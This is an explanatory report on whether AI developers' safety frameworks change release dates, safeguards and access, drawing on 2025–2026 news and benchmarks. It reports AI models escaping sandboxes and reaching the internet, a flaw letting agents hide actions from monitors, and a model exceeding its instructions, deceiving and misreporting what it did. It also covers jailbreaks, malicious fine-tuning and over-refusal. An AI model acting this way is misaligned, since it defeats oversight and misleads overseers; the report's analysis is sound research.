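In a second incident, on 20 September, a research model in training that was supposed to work offline exploited a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI's monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes, but stopping the run took about two and a half hours more. In August, OpenAI had told its teams to pause an activity if they could not confirm within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert was false. If this alert had that priority, the response took about five times as long as the rule allowed.

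OpenAI then stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its restricted research environments, and they found several. Some agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI said it had found no route that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors (ANI, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). It fixed the flaws, cut off internet access and restarted training on 1 October.

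A security failure caused this halt, but test results helped decide when it ended. The public learned of the restart only on 23 October, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another safety research organisation, had described weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems during an earlier pilot review. One weakness would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but neither organisation had checked the repairs.

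### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, while training was still paused, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. The model was an update of GPT-6 Astra for long tasks with little human supervision. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that the model had sometimes exceeded its instructions without checking back and had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. In some tests it inaccurately described what it had done. The Free Press Journal, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, added that the model had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, but did not identify them.

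*OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI had made the model less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, and had to balance this persistence against unauthorised behaviour. The 20 September incident involved a different model, so GPT-6.1 Astra's own test results are the most likely reason for the delay.

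However, OpenAI's complaint was that the model did things it had no permission to do, so these were not dangerous capability evaluations. The results may still be linked to the framework. When it rated GPT-6 Astra critical, OpenAI said that a model with such cyber skills must have safeguards against both malicious users and its own unauthorised actions. If GPT-6.1 Astra was as capable as its predecessor, poor results on staying within its authority would count against its safeguards under the framework. This is an inference from OpenAI's earlier post. Jain's quoted remarks mention a bar for safety and alignment but do not name a threshold.

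OpenAI's standard for release was partly how a model compared with the previous one. It had described GPT-6 Astra as its most aligned model so far, after testing whether models would attack the security systems around them when given almost impossible tasks. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of simulated tests without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a different simulation. The case of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that OpenAI's tests could count against a release, but a model that passed them could still behave badly in another organisation's tests.

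OpenAI is unlikely to have held back the model for publicity alone, because doing so was commercially damaging. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 only six days earlier, and OpenAI had to hold its annual developer conference without the new model. Favourable attention may still have made the choice easier. The announcement came one day before technology executives were due to meet President Trump, and shortly after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had backed calls for a slowdown.

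OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg, in *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), described it as a new version that followed an effort to establish stronger safeguards. If it replaced GPT-6.1 Astra, the shelving delayed the release of OpenAI's best model by 17 to 47 days, depending on when in October the earlier model would have launched. ASCII.jp reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first publicly released model that OpenAI had rated "high" for its ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI still made it available to paying subscribers and developers, which is consistent with a framework that calls for safeguards at "high" and a halt only at "critical".

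The next day, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI wrote that its new requirements "slow the pace of model releases" and gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it had held back. This is the company's description of its own conduct, and the requirements were largely new. On the day it shelved the model, OpenAI had published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which said that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still writing the framework that would make this a rule. By its own account, it had strengthened its requirements after the Hugging Face incident, so the incident seems to have led to stricter rules, which may then have affected the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

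### Delays for other reasons

Other companies with frameworks have also announced safety delays. Meta announced one for a version of its Muse model, and OpenAI postponed an open-weight model in 2025 to run more safety tests. But developers also postpone models for reasons unrelated to safety. In April 2025, Altman said GPT-5 would arrive later than planned because combining its parts had been harder than expected.

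xAI gave a similar kind of explanation for Grok 4.7. According to a short item by Bianews, *马斯克宣布Gork 4.7延迟发布* (2026), Musk said that training had probably penalised long answers too heavily, so the model gave up early on hard problems and needed a few more days. GPT-6.1 Astra had the opposite fault, since it kept going when it should have stopped to ask. Both companies held back a model whose training had produced the wrong amount of persistence, but only OpenAI described the problem as one of safety. A model that abandons hard tasks is mostly a disappointing product, so the different labels are reasonable. But a model that oversteps its instructions is a disappointing product too, and a company without a framework might have held back GPT-6.1 Astra for that reason alone.

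Musk said that rewriting the software used for reinforcement learning and for running Grok 4.8 had taken extra time, and that the training data had needed a lot of cleaning. *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (IBTimes UK, 2026) quotes him as saying that the model was not as good as Claude Opus 5.5. We can't tell from these remarks whether xAI's dangerous capability evaluations affected the schedule.

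Developers without a framework also have technical delays. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had put off its R2 model after failing to train it on Huawei chips. Comparing launch dates alone might make that delay look like caution. A company that keeps its plans private can also postpone a launch unnoticed, so a lack of announced safety delays at DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral would be weak evidence that they never had one.

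### What the missing training dates hide

Suppose two developers each launch a model on 30 April and publish a safety report the same day. One finished training on 1 March and spent 60 days on tests and safeguards. The other finished on 23 April and spent a week. Both have a documentation lag of zero, although one waited more than eight times as long as the other to release its model. If a third developer also tested for 60 days but didn't publish its report until June because nobody had written it up, its lag would make the release look rushed.

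The lags in the table are therefore evidence about disclosure, not about who tested for longer or who would have launched earlier without a framework. They suggest that in mid-2025 xAI was worse at disclosure than Anthropic or OpenAI usually were. Google's late card and the missing one for GPT-4.1 show that having a framework did not guarantee a prompt report.

If every developer published the date it finished training the released version, researchers could calculate the wait before launch. But for GPT-6 Astra, that wait would leave out part of the delay, because some of the pauses came while OpenAI was still training the model. Those weeks would count as training time, so the wait could look as short as that of a developer that had never paused.

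## Do models from developers without frameworks have weaker safeguards?

On average, models from developers without safety frameworks are easier to misuse, but the two groups overlap a lot. In tests from spring 2026, Alibaba's model resisted harmful requests as well as OpenAI's, although Alibaba has no framework. Google has one, but its model answered almost every hazardous virology question. Safeguards are easier to study than release dates because anyone with access to a model can send it harmful requests and count the refusals. It is harder to tell whether a good result comes from a framework, money or government rules.

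### What outsiders can measure

Developers usually protect a model in several layers. Refusal training teaches the model to turn down harmful requests. Filters, often separate models called classifiers, screen the inputs and outputs of the developer's service. Monitoring looks for misuse over a longer period and can lead the developer to suspend an account. Someone who downloads a model and runs it privately gets only the refusal training, and can remove it.

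Most evaluators start with the compliance rate, the share of clearly harmful requests that a model fulfils. They then repeat the test with jailbreaks, prompts written to get around safeguards. Good tests also include harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) presents an index that applies all three tests to many developers' models using one method. The index also distinguishes refusals by the developer's service from refusals by the model.

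The results depend heavily on how obvious the harm is. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, gave about 30 models 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that models usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dangerous, and were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low. Results also depend on how hard testers try to get around the safeguards. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" ratings on the AILuminate safety benchmark under normal use, but that jailbreaks lowered the safety performance of every model tested.

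### Benchmark scores by developer

The Future of Life Institute collected public benchmark results in May 2026 for eight of the nine developers in its index. It had none for Meta's Muse Spark. The table gives five of the measures. HELM Safety, from Stanford, averages tests of jailbreak resistance, social bias and other harms. AIR-Bench sends a model 5,694 requests that break government rules or company policies and counts how many it refuses. The other three, from the Center for AI Safety, measure how well AI agents resist malicious instructions, whether models answer virology questions that experts think they should refuse, and how often models lie under pressure (MASK).

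| Developer and model | Framework | HELM Safety (higher is better) | AIR-Bench (higher is better) | Agent attacks (lower is better) | Hazardous virology (lower is better) | Lying, MASK (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | 0.96 | 0.86 | 44.5 | 42.3 | 17.1 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Yes | 0.97 | 0.93 | 41.5 | 84.0 | 9.9 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 0.87 | 0.77 | 68.0 | 99.5 | 53.8 |
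| xAI, Grok 4.3 | Weak | 0.87 | 0.77 | 90.1 | 43.9 | 48.3 |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.1 | No | 0.81 | 0.94 | 75.8 | 98.4 | 15.8 |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen 3.6 Max | No | 0.98 | 0.86 | No score | 99.5 | 38.5 |
| DeepSeek, V4 Pro | No | 0.80 | 0.78 | 90.9 | 100.0 | 32.6 |
| Mistral, Large 3 | No | 0.67 | 0.40 | 90.9 | 100.0 | 58.6 |

The institute describes the virology column as a refusal rate, but it counts lower scores as better when it averages the results. The figures must therefore be the percentage of questions a model did not refuse.

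On HELM Safety, the four developers with a framework average 0.92 and the four without one average 0.82. On AIR-Bench, the averages are about 0.83 and 0.75. If Mistral is excluded, the gap on HELM Safety falls by about half, and on AIR-Bench the developers without a framework score slightly higher. Mistral is the only company in the table that has no framework and doesn't have to pass a Chinese security assessment, so we would expect it to score low if either kind of rule improved safeguards. But a single company could score badly for many other reasons.

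Chinese models' high scores on AIR-Bench are less surprising given that Chinese law already specifies what companies' models should refuse. The benchmark also rewards caution without penalising excessive caution. GLM-5.1 had the best AIR-Bench score but scored only 0.46 on XSTest, a part of HELM Safety that checks whether a model balances helpfulness with harmlessness. It may refuse many requests, including some it should answer.

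### Hazardous virology questions

The groups differ most clearly on virology questions, where the average share answered is 67% for developers with a framework and over 99% for those without. Every developer without a framework made a model that answered at least 98% of the questions. Nearly all frameworks cover biological weapons, so if frameworks have an effect anywhere, they should have one here.

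The results within the framework group also fit the developers' risk ratings. Claude Opus 4.7, for which Anthropic's framework required strong safeguards, answered 42% of the questions. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI rated "high", answered 84%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google placed below its warning level, answered 99.5%. xAI gave its models no risk level, but its policy put limits on answers to restricted biology queries, and Grok 4.3 answered 44%.

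This is what gating would look like if companies strengthened safeguards only where their frameworks required it, but that explanation was fitted to four results after the fact. The pattern could also be chance. There are 56 ways to choose three developers from eight, and in only four of them do all three have frameworks. If frameworks were irrelevant, the three lowest virology scores would therefore all belong to the framework group one time in 14. The true probability of a coincidence like this is higher, because the table has several columns and this is the most striking one.

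xAI's adviser Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, so the favourable virology score comes from an organisation with ties to the company. There is no obvious sign of favouritism, since Grok 4.3 did almost as badly as any model on agent attacks.

A 100% refusal rate also doesn't have to be the goal. Experts chose these questions because the answers could help someone misuse a virus, but the same answers help legitimate laboratories. A company might let a model answer them if it judges that the model adds little to what a virologist already knows. Google's low rating for Gemini 3.1 Pro would be a reason for that choice. DeepSeek and Mistral reported no biological evaluations for their flagships, so outsiders can't tell whether they considered how much their models add.

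### Government tests of Chinese models

*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, published in July 2026 by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is the most detailed government comparison of safeguards. It compares Z.ai's open-weight model with models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and also includes two other Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6.

CAISI wrote 30 cyberattack requests, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. It sent each one plainly, then again with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on the model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests in both versions, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 10 longer tasks that involved building an attack on a software flaw, without saying that the purpose was malicious. GLM-5.2 refused none of them, though each could run to 300 turns.

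GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. This agrees with the virology scores in the table, where GLM-5.1 answered nearly every question.

However, CAISI tested the two groups differently. It tested the American models as the public gets them, with the developers' filters on, but it downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers without adding filters. This is a fair test of what a malicious user could obtain, since they could download the models too. But it is weaker evidence about Z.ai's own efforts, because CAISI never tested the service that Z.ai runs for its customers. The comparison therefore does not separate the effect of having no framework from the effect of releasing the weights.

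Weaker safeguards would also matter less on a less capable model, and frameworks are designed to require less at lower levels of capability. The difference in capability probably does not explain the whole gap in safeguards. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's cyber skills were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, one of the American models in its safeguard tests. It did not make the same comparison for biology.

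NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes an earlier evaluation in which DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones on security. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI tested three DeepSeek models against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and three OpenAI models, and that DeepSeek's gave harmful answers to public jailbreaks. The most useful comparison of the four is OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose weights are public, like those of DeepSeek's models. OpenAI has a framework but can't filter what people do with a model they have downloaded.

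The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI assessed Kimi K3, a newer Moonshot model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop attacks. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. These figures measure the models' full capabilities and cannot be used to compare safeguards, because the institutes switched off the American developers' filters. The Future of Life Institute does not grade Moonshot either, so the company is not in the classification used here.

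More recent models may go without a comparable test. CAISI (now CAISSI) stopped publishing its regular assessments around August, according to *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, an article on the news aggregator Head Topics.

### What developers report about their safeguards

The virology result for Grok 4.3 suggests that xAI's biology safeguards, which include the filters described in the Grok 4 model card, stop many hazardous questions. But 44% is far above the policy's limit of fewer than 1 in 20. This doesn't prove a breach, because the Center for AI Safety and xAI used different questions.

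On MASK, the center measured a 48.3% rate of lying for Grok 4.3, just under the policy's 50% limit but much higher than Anthropic's 17.1% or OpenAI's 9.9%. CyberScoop reported that SplxAI, which tests AI systems by attacking them, had earlier run Grok 4 through more than 1,000 attack scenarios and called it "not suitable for enterprises" without substantial security instructions.

In tests of ChatGPT agent, a 2025 OpenAI product that can operate a web browser, 16 outside researchers with doctorates relevant to biosafety submitted 110 attacks, according to amamreza786 (2025), an anonymous blog that summarises the system card. Sixteen of the attacks exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds, and OpenAI fixed the problems before launch. If the blog is accurate, test results changed the terms of this release, although the fixes did not necessarily delay it.

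CyberScoop reports that after government testers found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many kinds of harmful request, Anthropic rebuilt its whole safeguard system instead of patching the flaw. The safeguards had been weaker than Anthropic hoped, but the company learned this because it had given outsiders unusually deep access. Developers that invite less testing may have similar flaws that nobody has found.

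Some companies also pay members of the public to find flaws. The Future of Life Institute lists payments of up to $35,000 from Anthropic for a new universal jailbreak of its biology filters, and $25,000 from OpenAI for the first to defeat all of GPT-5.5's biology safeguards. xAI pays for ordinary security flaws but not for flaws in the model's behaviour. The institute found no public programme at DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. These rewards are small for companies of this size, so the difference probably reflects priorities more than budgets.

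### The Government Accountability Office's test

In spring 2026, investigators at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits government programmes for Congress, secretly tested four AI services, which GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* names as Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. The safeguards on all four initially triggered, but in less than 12 hours the investigators got around them and obtained information for planning an attack. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) gives the versions as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash.

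The developers of all four had published frameworks at the time, although xAI's was weak. The GAO chose the most widely used American services and tested none from a developer without a framework. Its results therefore do not establish which group has better safeguards, but they show that a determined user could get dangerous help despite a developer's framework.

The GAO's results also can't be used to rank the four services. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that the GAO ran one test on each service. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that investigators randomly assigned two services to plan a bombing and two to plan an attack on the electrical grid, and left the services' names out of the detailed results. The GAO agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials for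 statistical significance.

Most frameworks also don't cover conventional bombs or physical attacks on the grid. The GAO mainly tested the general safeguards that companies apply to violent requests, not the extra ones that frameworks require once a model crosses a capability threshold. A biology filter, for example, might not affect either scenario.

It is also uncertain how much the models contributed. The investigators combined the answers with outside sources and their own experience, and OpenAI asked which details had come from ChatGPT. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic questioned whether the chatbots offered any advantage over an internet search. The GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful, but said measuring any gain in speed was beyond its scope.

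Monitoring helped little. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. Two removed parts of the chat histories, and the GAO could not tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors. OpenAI later sent GPT-6 Astra the requests behind 325 of the responses. The model generally refused more of them or gave safer answers, but nobody outside the company checked this. According to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, SpaceXAI, as Grok's maker is now called, said it had improved its training, its moderation and the model's refusal of disguised criminal requests since the test.

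### Frameworks or money?

If frameworks alone explained the gap, it should appear only on the dangers they cover. Few frameworks address lying under pressure, and there the averages are close, at 32% for developers with a framework and 36% for those without. But most frameworks don't focus on agent attacks either, and there the gap is large, at 61 against 86. That suggests another cause, perhaps that Anthropic and OpenAI spend more on making agents safe for business customers. Money is not enough by itself, though, since Google can afford any safeguard that Anthropic can, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still answered almost every virology question.

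Newer results also vary widely within single companies. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan published a tracker covering 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that hidden malicious instructions compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon only 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, one of the best results. But Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated to get a good score in 62.8% of tests for that behaviour, compared with 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The same framework covers both Google models, so it can't explain why they performed so differently.

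Gray Swan also found that open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate. Three of the four developers without a framework release the weights of their best models, so it is difficult to tell whether weaker safeguards come from open weights or from the lack of a framework. Some open models do refuse about as well as Claude. Ubicloud, a cloud provider, tested three of them against Claude on well-known safety benchmarks. Kimi and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra scored within 1.4 points of Claude, while DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged about 15 points less than Nemotron. But a model that scores close to Claude on these benchmarks can still be much less guarded on the dangers that frameworks were written for. In CAISI's tests, Kimi K2.6 answered more sensitive biology questions than GLM-5.2, which itself answered far more than the American models.

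Governments can also change safeguards directly. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot all released models with weaker offensive cyber skills in late 2026, after China proposed to ban exports of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure. Tencent removed some cyber functions from its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Removing a skill may protect better than training a model to refuse, because a user can't recover the skill by stripping out refusals. If the cyber gap between Chinese and American models narrows after this, the proposed ban is more likely to be the cause than any company's framework.

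## Do developers without frameworks give wider access?

Developers without safety frameworks usually give wider access to their best models. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral let anyone download theirs, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google run theirs as a service and in 2026 limited some functions, or whole models, to selected users. But frameworks explain less of this difference than they seem to. Anthropic said that its framework did not require the year's first big restricted launch, and it cut off all users of Claude Fable 5 for 19 days because of a government order. Mistral, which had no framework in June 2026, released its next flagship in stages.

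### Four access tiers

The table runs from the narrowest tier to the widest.

| Access tier | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted partners | Organisations the developer has chosen | Monitor use, withdraw access | Claude Mythos Preview |
| Verified users | Organisations that apply and pass a check | Monitor use, withdraw access | Advanced cyber functions of Claude Opus 5.5 |
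| General paid access | Anyone who pays | Filter requests, suspend accounts, withdraw the model | Claude Fable 5 |
| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Very little | DeepSeek V4 Pro |

A developer that runs a model itself can add a filter or shut the model down, but it can't recall copies of weights it has published. Still, open weights don't give everyone access to a model. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, all the examples in that model's documentation run it on eight graphics processors, and anyone selling it as a service needs a separate licence. That would stop a hobbyist, but not a criminal group that could rent a server.

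Access varies within both groups. Alibaba Cloud has no framework but offers its best Qwen model only through its own service, while Google has a framework but publishes the weights of its smaller Gemma models.

A developer can also release one model at two levels of access. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 to the public and offers Mythos 5.2 only to organisations it has vetted. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes them as the same underlying model, but safeguards block or limit Fable's work in risky areas such as cyberattacks and biology. On a test of scientific research, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, so the public loses little outside those areas. A study of access has to record who can use each function, because listing Fable 5.2 as generally available would hide the restriction.

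### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, but chose not to sell it to the public. Under an initiative called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to companies that would use it to find and fix flaws in important software. Fortune (2026) named Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft among them, and reported that roughly 40 more organisations responsible for critical software would get access. On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 new organisations would join the first 50 or so, provided they met its security requirements.

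Anthropic attributed the limit to its test results, which showed that Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. In the system card, Anthropic explained that these skills would help attackers as well as defenders if the model were widely available. But it states in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements", meaning those of its own framework. Under that policy, the company weighed the risks from known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned models and automated research. It judged all four low enough, and did not think that general release would make the risk from novel weapons high.

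So Anthropic used test results, rather than a capability threshold, to decide who could use the model. If the footnote is right, the framework had no direct effect on access. It may still have had an indirect effect, since a company that must test every major model for severe risks will probably have more staff who can recognise an alarming cyber result. Comparing launches can't separate that effect from the company's general caution.

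Scarce computing power could also explain a small launch, because large models are expensive to run, and Anthropic would have had little reason to advertise that motive. It is a less convincing explanation for the later limits. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, so their answers should cost about the same to produce, yet only Mythos requires vetting.

Anthropic also restricted the model inside the company. Early signs in training suggested that it would be very capable, so for the first time Anthropic held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. The review was meant to reduce the chance that the model would damage internal systems. The model passed, and widespread internal use began on 24 February. Wide use did depend on the review, but a day is short compared with the 10 days that annawang's proposal for internal deployments would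 start with.

The start of outside access is harder to date because Anthropic's April announcement included testimonials from launch partners, who must have used the model before then. The company offered a model of this class, Fable 5, to the general public nine weeks after the announcement. The restricted period would be longer if counted from the partners' first use.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

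Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners on 9 June 2026. Three days later, a US export control order barred foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from using either model. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it shut off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Fable 5 was on general paid access, which doesn't include the checks of a verified tier. If Anthropic had already checked its users' nationality, it might have been able to keep serving Americans.

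The order followed a report from researchers at Amazon who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic disputed that this was dangerous. In its own tests, weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the demonstration. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that applying this standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It supported a government power to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

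Anthropic had an interest in playing down the report. But the company's comparison with weaker models matters, because withdrawing Fable 5 would not have removed a skill that attackers could get elsewhere. The order was also possible only because Anthropic ran the model itself, since no government could have recalled downloaded weights in the same way.

On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to resume using Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that, by Anthropic's account, blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic said CAISI researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extremely strong.

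An evaluation changed both access and safeguards in this case, but outsiders ran it and the state enforced the consequences. A study would be wrong to count the 19 days as caution caused by Anthropic's framework, because the company had already run the tests it thought necessary and launched.

Fable 5 also returned with a usage limit. Until 7 July, most subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on it, and after that they had to buy credits. The likely reason is computing power or price rather than safety, because the limit applied regardless of what users asked the model to do.

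### GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

The release of GPT-6 Astra is the best evidence that a framework narrowed access. Two days after confirming the model's "critical" rating for cyberattacks, OpenAI began the rollout with selected organisations and said paying ChatGPT users and developers would follow within days. But the public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the full cyber functions to a small group of testers. OpenAI planned to widen access to less restricted versions through a programme called Daybreak.

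Unlike Anthropic with Mythos Preview, OpenAI tied this limit to a published threshold, but it might have restricted Astra without one. Boursorama's *Orange Cyberdefense annonce un partenariat avec Mistral sur la cybersécurité* reports that OpenAI announced a limited release of its own specialised cyber model soon after Anthropic limited Mythos. That was months before OpenAI rated any model critical. OpenAI was already keeping its strongest cyber functions from the public, perhaps partly because its main rival did.

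The release of Google's Gemini 4 Argon is harder to interpret. Google announced the model on 30 September and, according to Business Today, restricted access at first. It may have been responding to a danger threshold in its framework, but companies also restrict access when they lack computing power or want early customers to find faults. Unless Google ties the restriction to a threshold, a study should record it without attributing it to the framework.

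### What the public versions will do

Tests by Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, show how restricted the public versions are. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* reports the October 2026 results of three cybersecurity tests. One of them, CyberGym, requires models to find, reproduce and patch real memory bugs in open-source software.

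| Model | Developer's framework | CWE-Bench | DeepsecBench | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | 63% | 37% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | 58% | 27% | 1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Yes | 57% | 24% | 78% |
| Grok 4.7 | Yes, but hard to check | 68% | 27% | 74% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | None in June 2026 | 56% | 20% | 74% |
| Mistral Large 4 (preview) | None in June 2026 | 51% | 16% | 82% |

Astra and Opus 5.5 almost certainly scored so low on CyberGym because they declined some of the tasks. They are very unlikely to have lacked the skill, since both did better than Mistral's model on the other two tests. The two models from developers without a safety framework did the same work for anyone who asked.

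GPT-6 Luna is the most informative row because it comes from the same company as Astra, under the same framework, and it did not decline. It was also weaker than Astra on both of the other tests. OpenAI restricted the stronger model and left the weaker one more open, as a capability threshold would require, and differences in company culture or market position can't explain this because both models are OpenAI's. However, this is only one pair of models, and OpenAI may have had other reasons to treat them differently, such as who it expected to buy each.

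The restrictions also block defensive work. CyberGym includes patching, so the refusals shut out people trying to fix their own software. Security teams can apply for advanced cyber functions on several models through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Whether that is enough depends on how many legitimate defenders apply and are approved, and how quickly. Project Glasswing reached about 50 organisations in its first two months, a tiny fraction of those that maintain software.

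### Grok and DeepSeek

xAI could have placed similar limits on Grok. Its framework of 30 June 2026, which lets it reserve a model's full functions for trusted partners, was in force before the launches of Grok 4.6 and 4.7. xAI also wrote there that it may give users of its mobile apps different features from those it gives businesses. The framework does not say whether xAI has done either.

The CyberGym result suggests that, as of October, xAI had not set access tiers for cyber skills. Grok 4.7 scored 74% on work that Astra and Opus 5.5 refused, and it had the highest score of the six on CWE-Bench. Artificial Analysis might have had special access, but it compares products for buyers, so it has good reason to test what buyers get. This doesn't mean that xAI broke its framework, which requires tiers only if xAI considers the risk unacceptable without them. xAI may have decided that the risk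 was acceptable. Two companies with frameworks could therefore set opposite terms of access for similar skills.

Musk's plan for a limited rollout of Grok 4.8 in November looks more like tiering, but the limit probably had more to do with an unfinished product than with danger. His explanations of the model's schedule concerned software and training data.

DeepSeek gave up that choice with V4 Pro by publishing the weights. Its models are less capable than the best American ones, so releasing their weights is less risky than releasing Astra's would be. An American company with a model as strong as Astra but no framework might well have kept it closed, at least so that it could charge for access. Comparing DeepSeek with OpenAI is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would have done without a framework. It would be fairer to compare only open-weight models.

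### OpenAI's gpt-oss and its Chinese rivals

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two models called gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek released open-weight models the same summer. All four companies gave the same access, so openness can't explain any difference in their testing.

OpenAI had postponed the launch twice. In June, Altman said the model needed more time because the research team had done something unexpected and impressive. On 11 July, with the launch due the following week, he postponed it again to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. He explained that weights can't be pulled back once they are out. The second delay lasted about three weeks.

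*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the main test, malicious fine-tuning, in which OpenAI's researchers tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as an attacker could. Ordinary tests run a model as its developer ships it, but someone who has the weights can train it further. The researchers therefore trained gpt-oss to stop refusing. They then trained it on biology tasks related to creating a threat, with access to web browsing, and separately on hacking challenges in a coding environment.

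OpenAI's researchers compared the results with two standards. The first was the company's own o3, a closed model it had rated below "high" in both areas. Even after malicious fine-tuning, gpt-oss did worse than o3, so OpenAI concluded that it was also below "high". The second was the best open-weight models already available, including Kimi K2 and versions of DeepSeek and Qwen. The researchers found that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities open to the public, but would not substantially advance them.

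OpenAI also asked outside experts to review the method, including METR and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Its model card reports that they made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11. The changes mostly improved the analysis and reporting.

| Model | Open-weight release | Published testing for severe dangers | Known effect on the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
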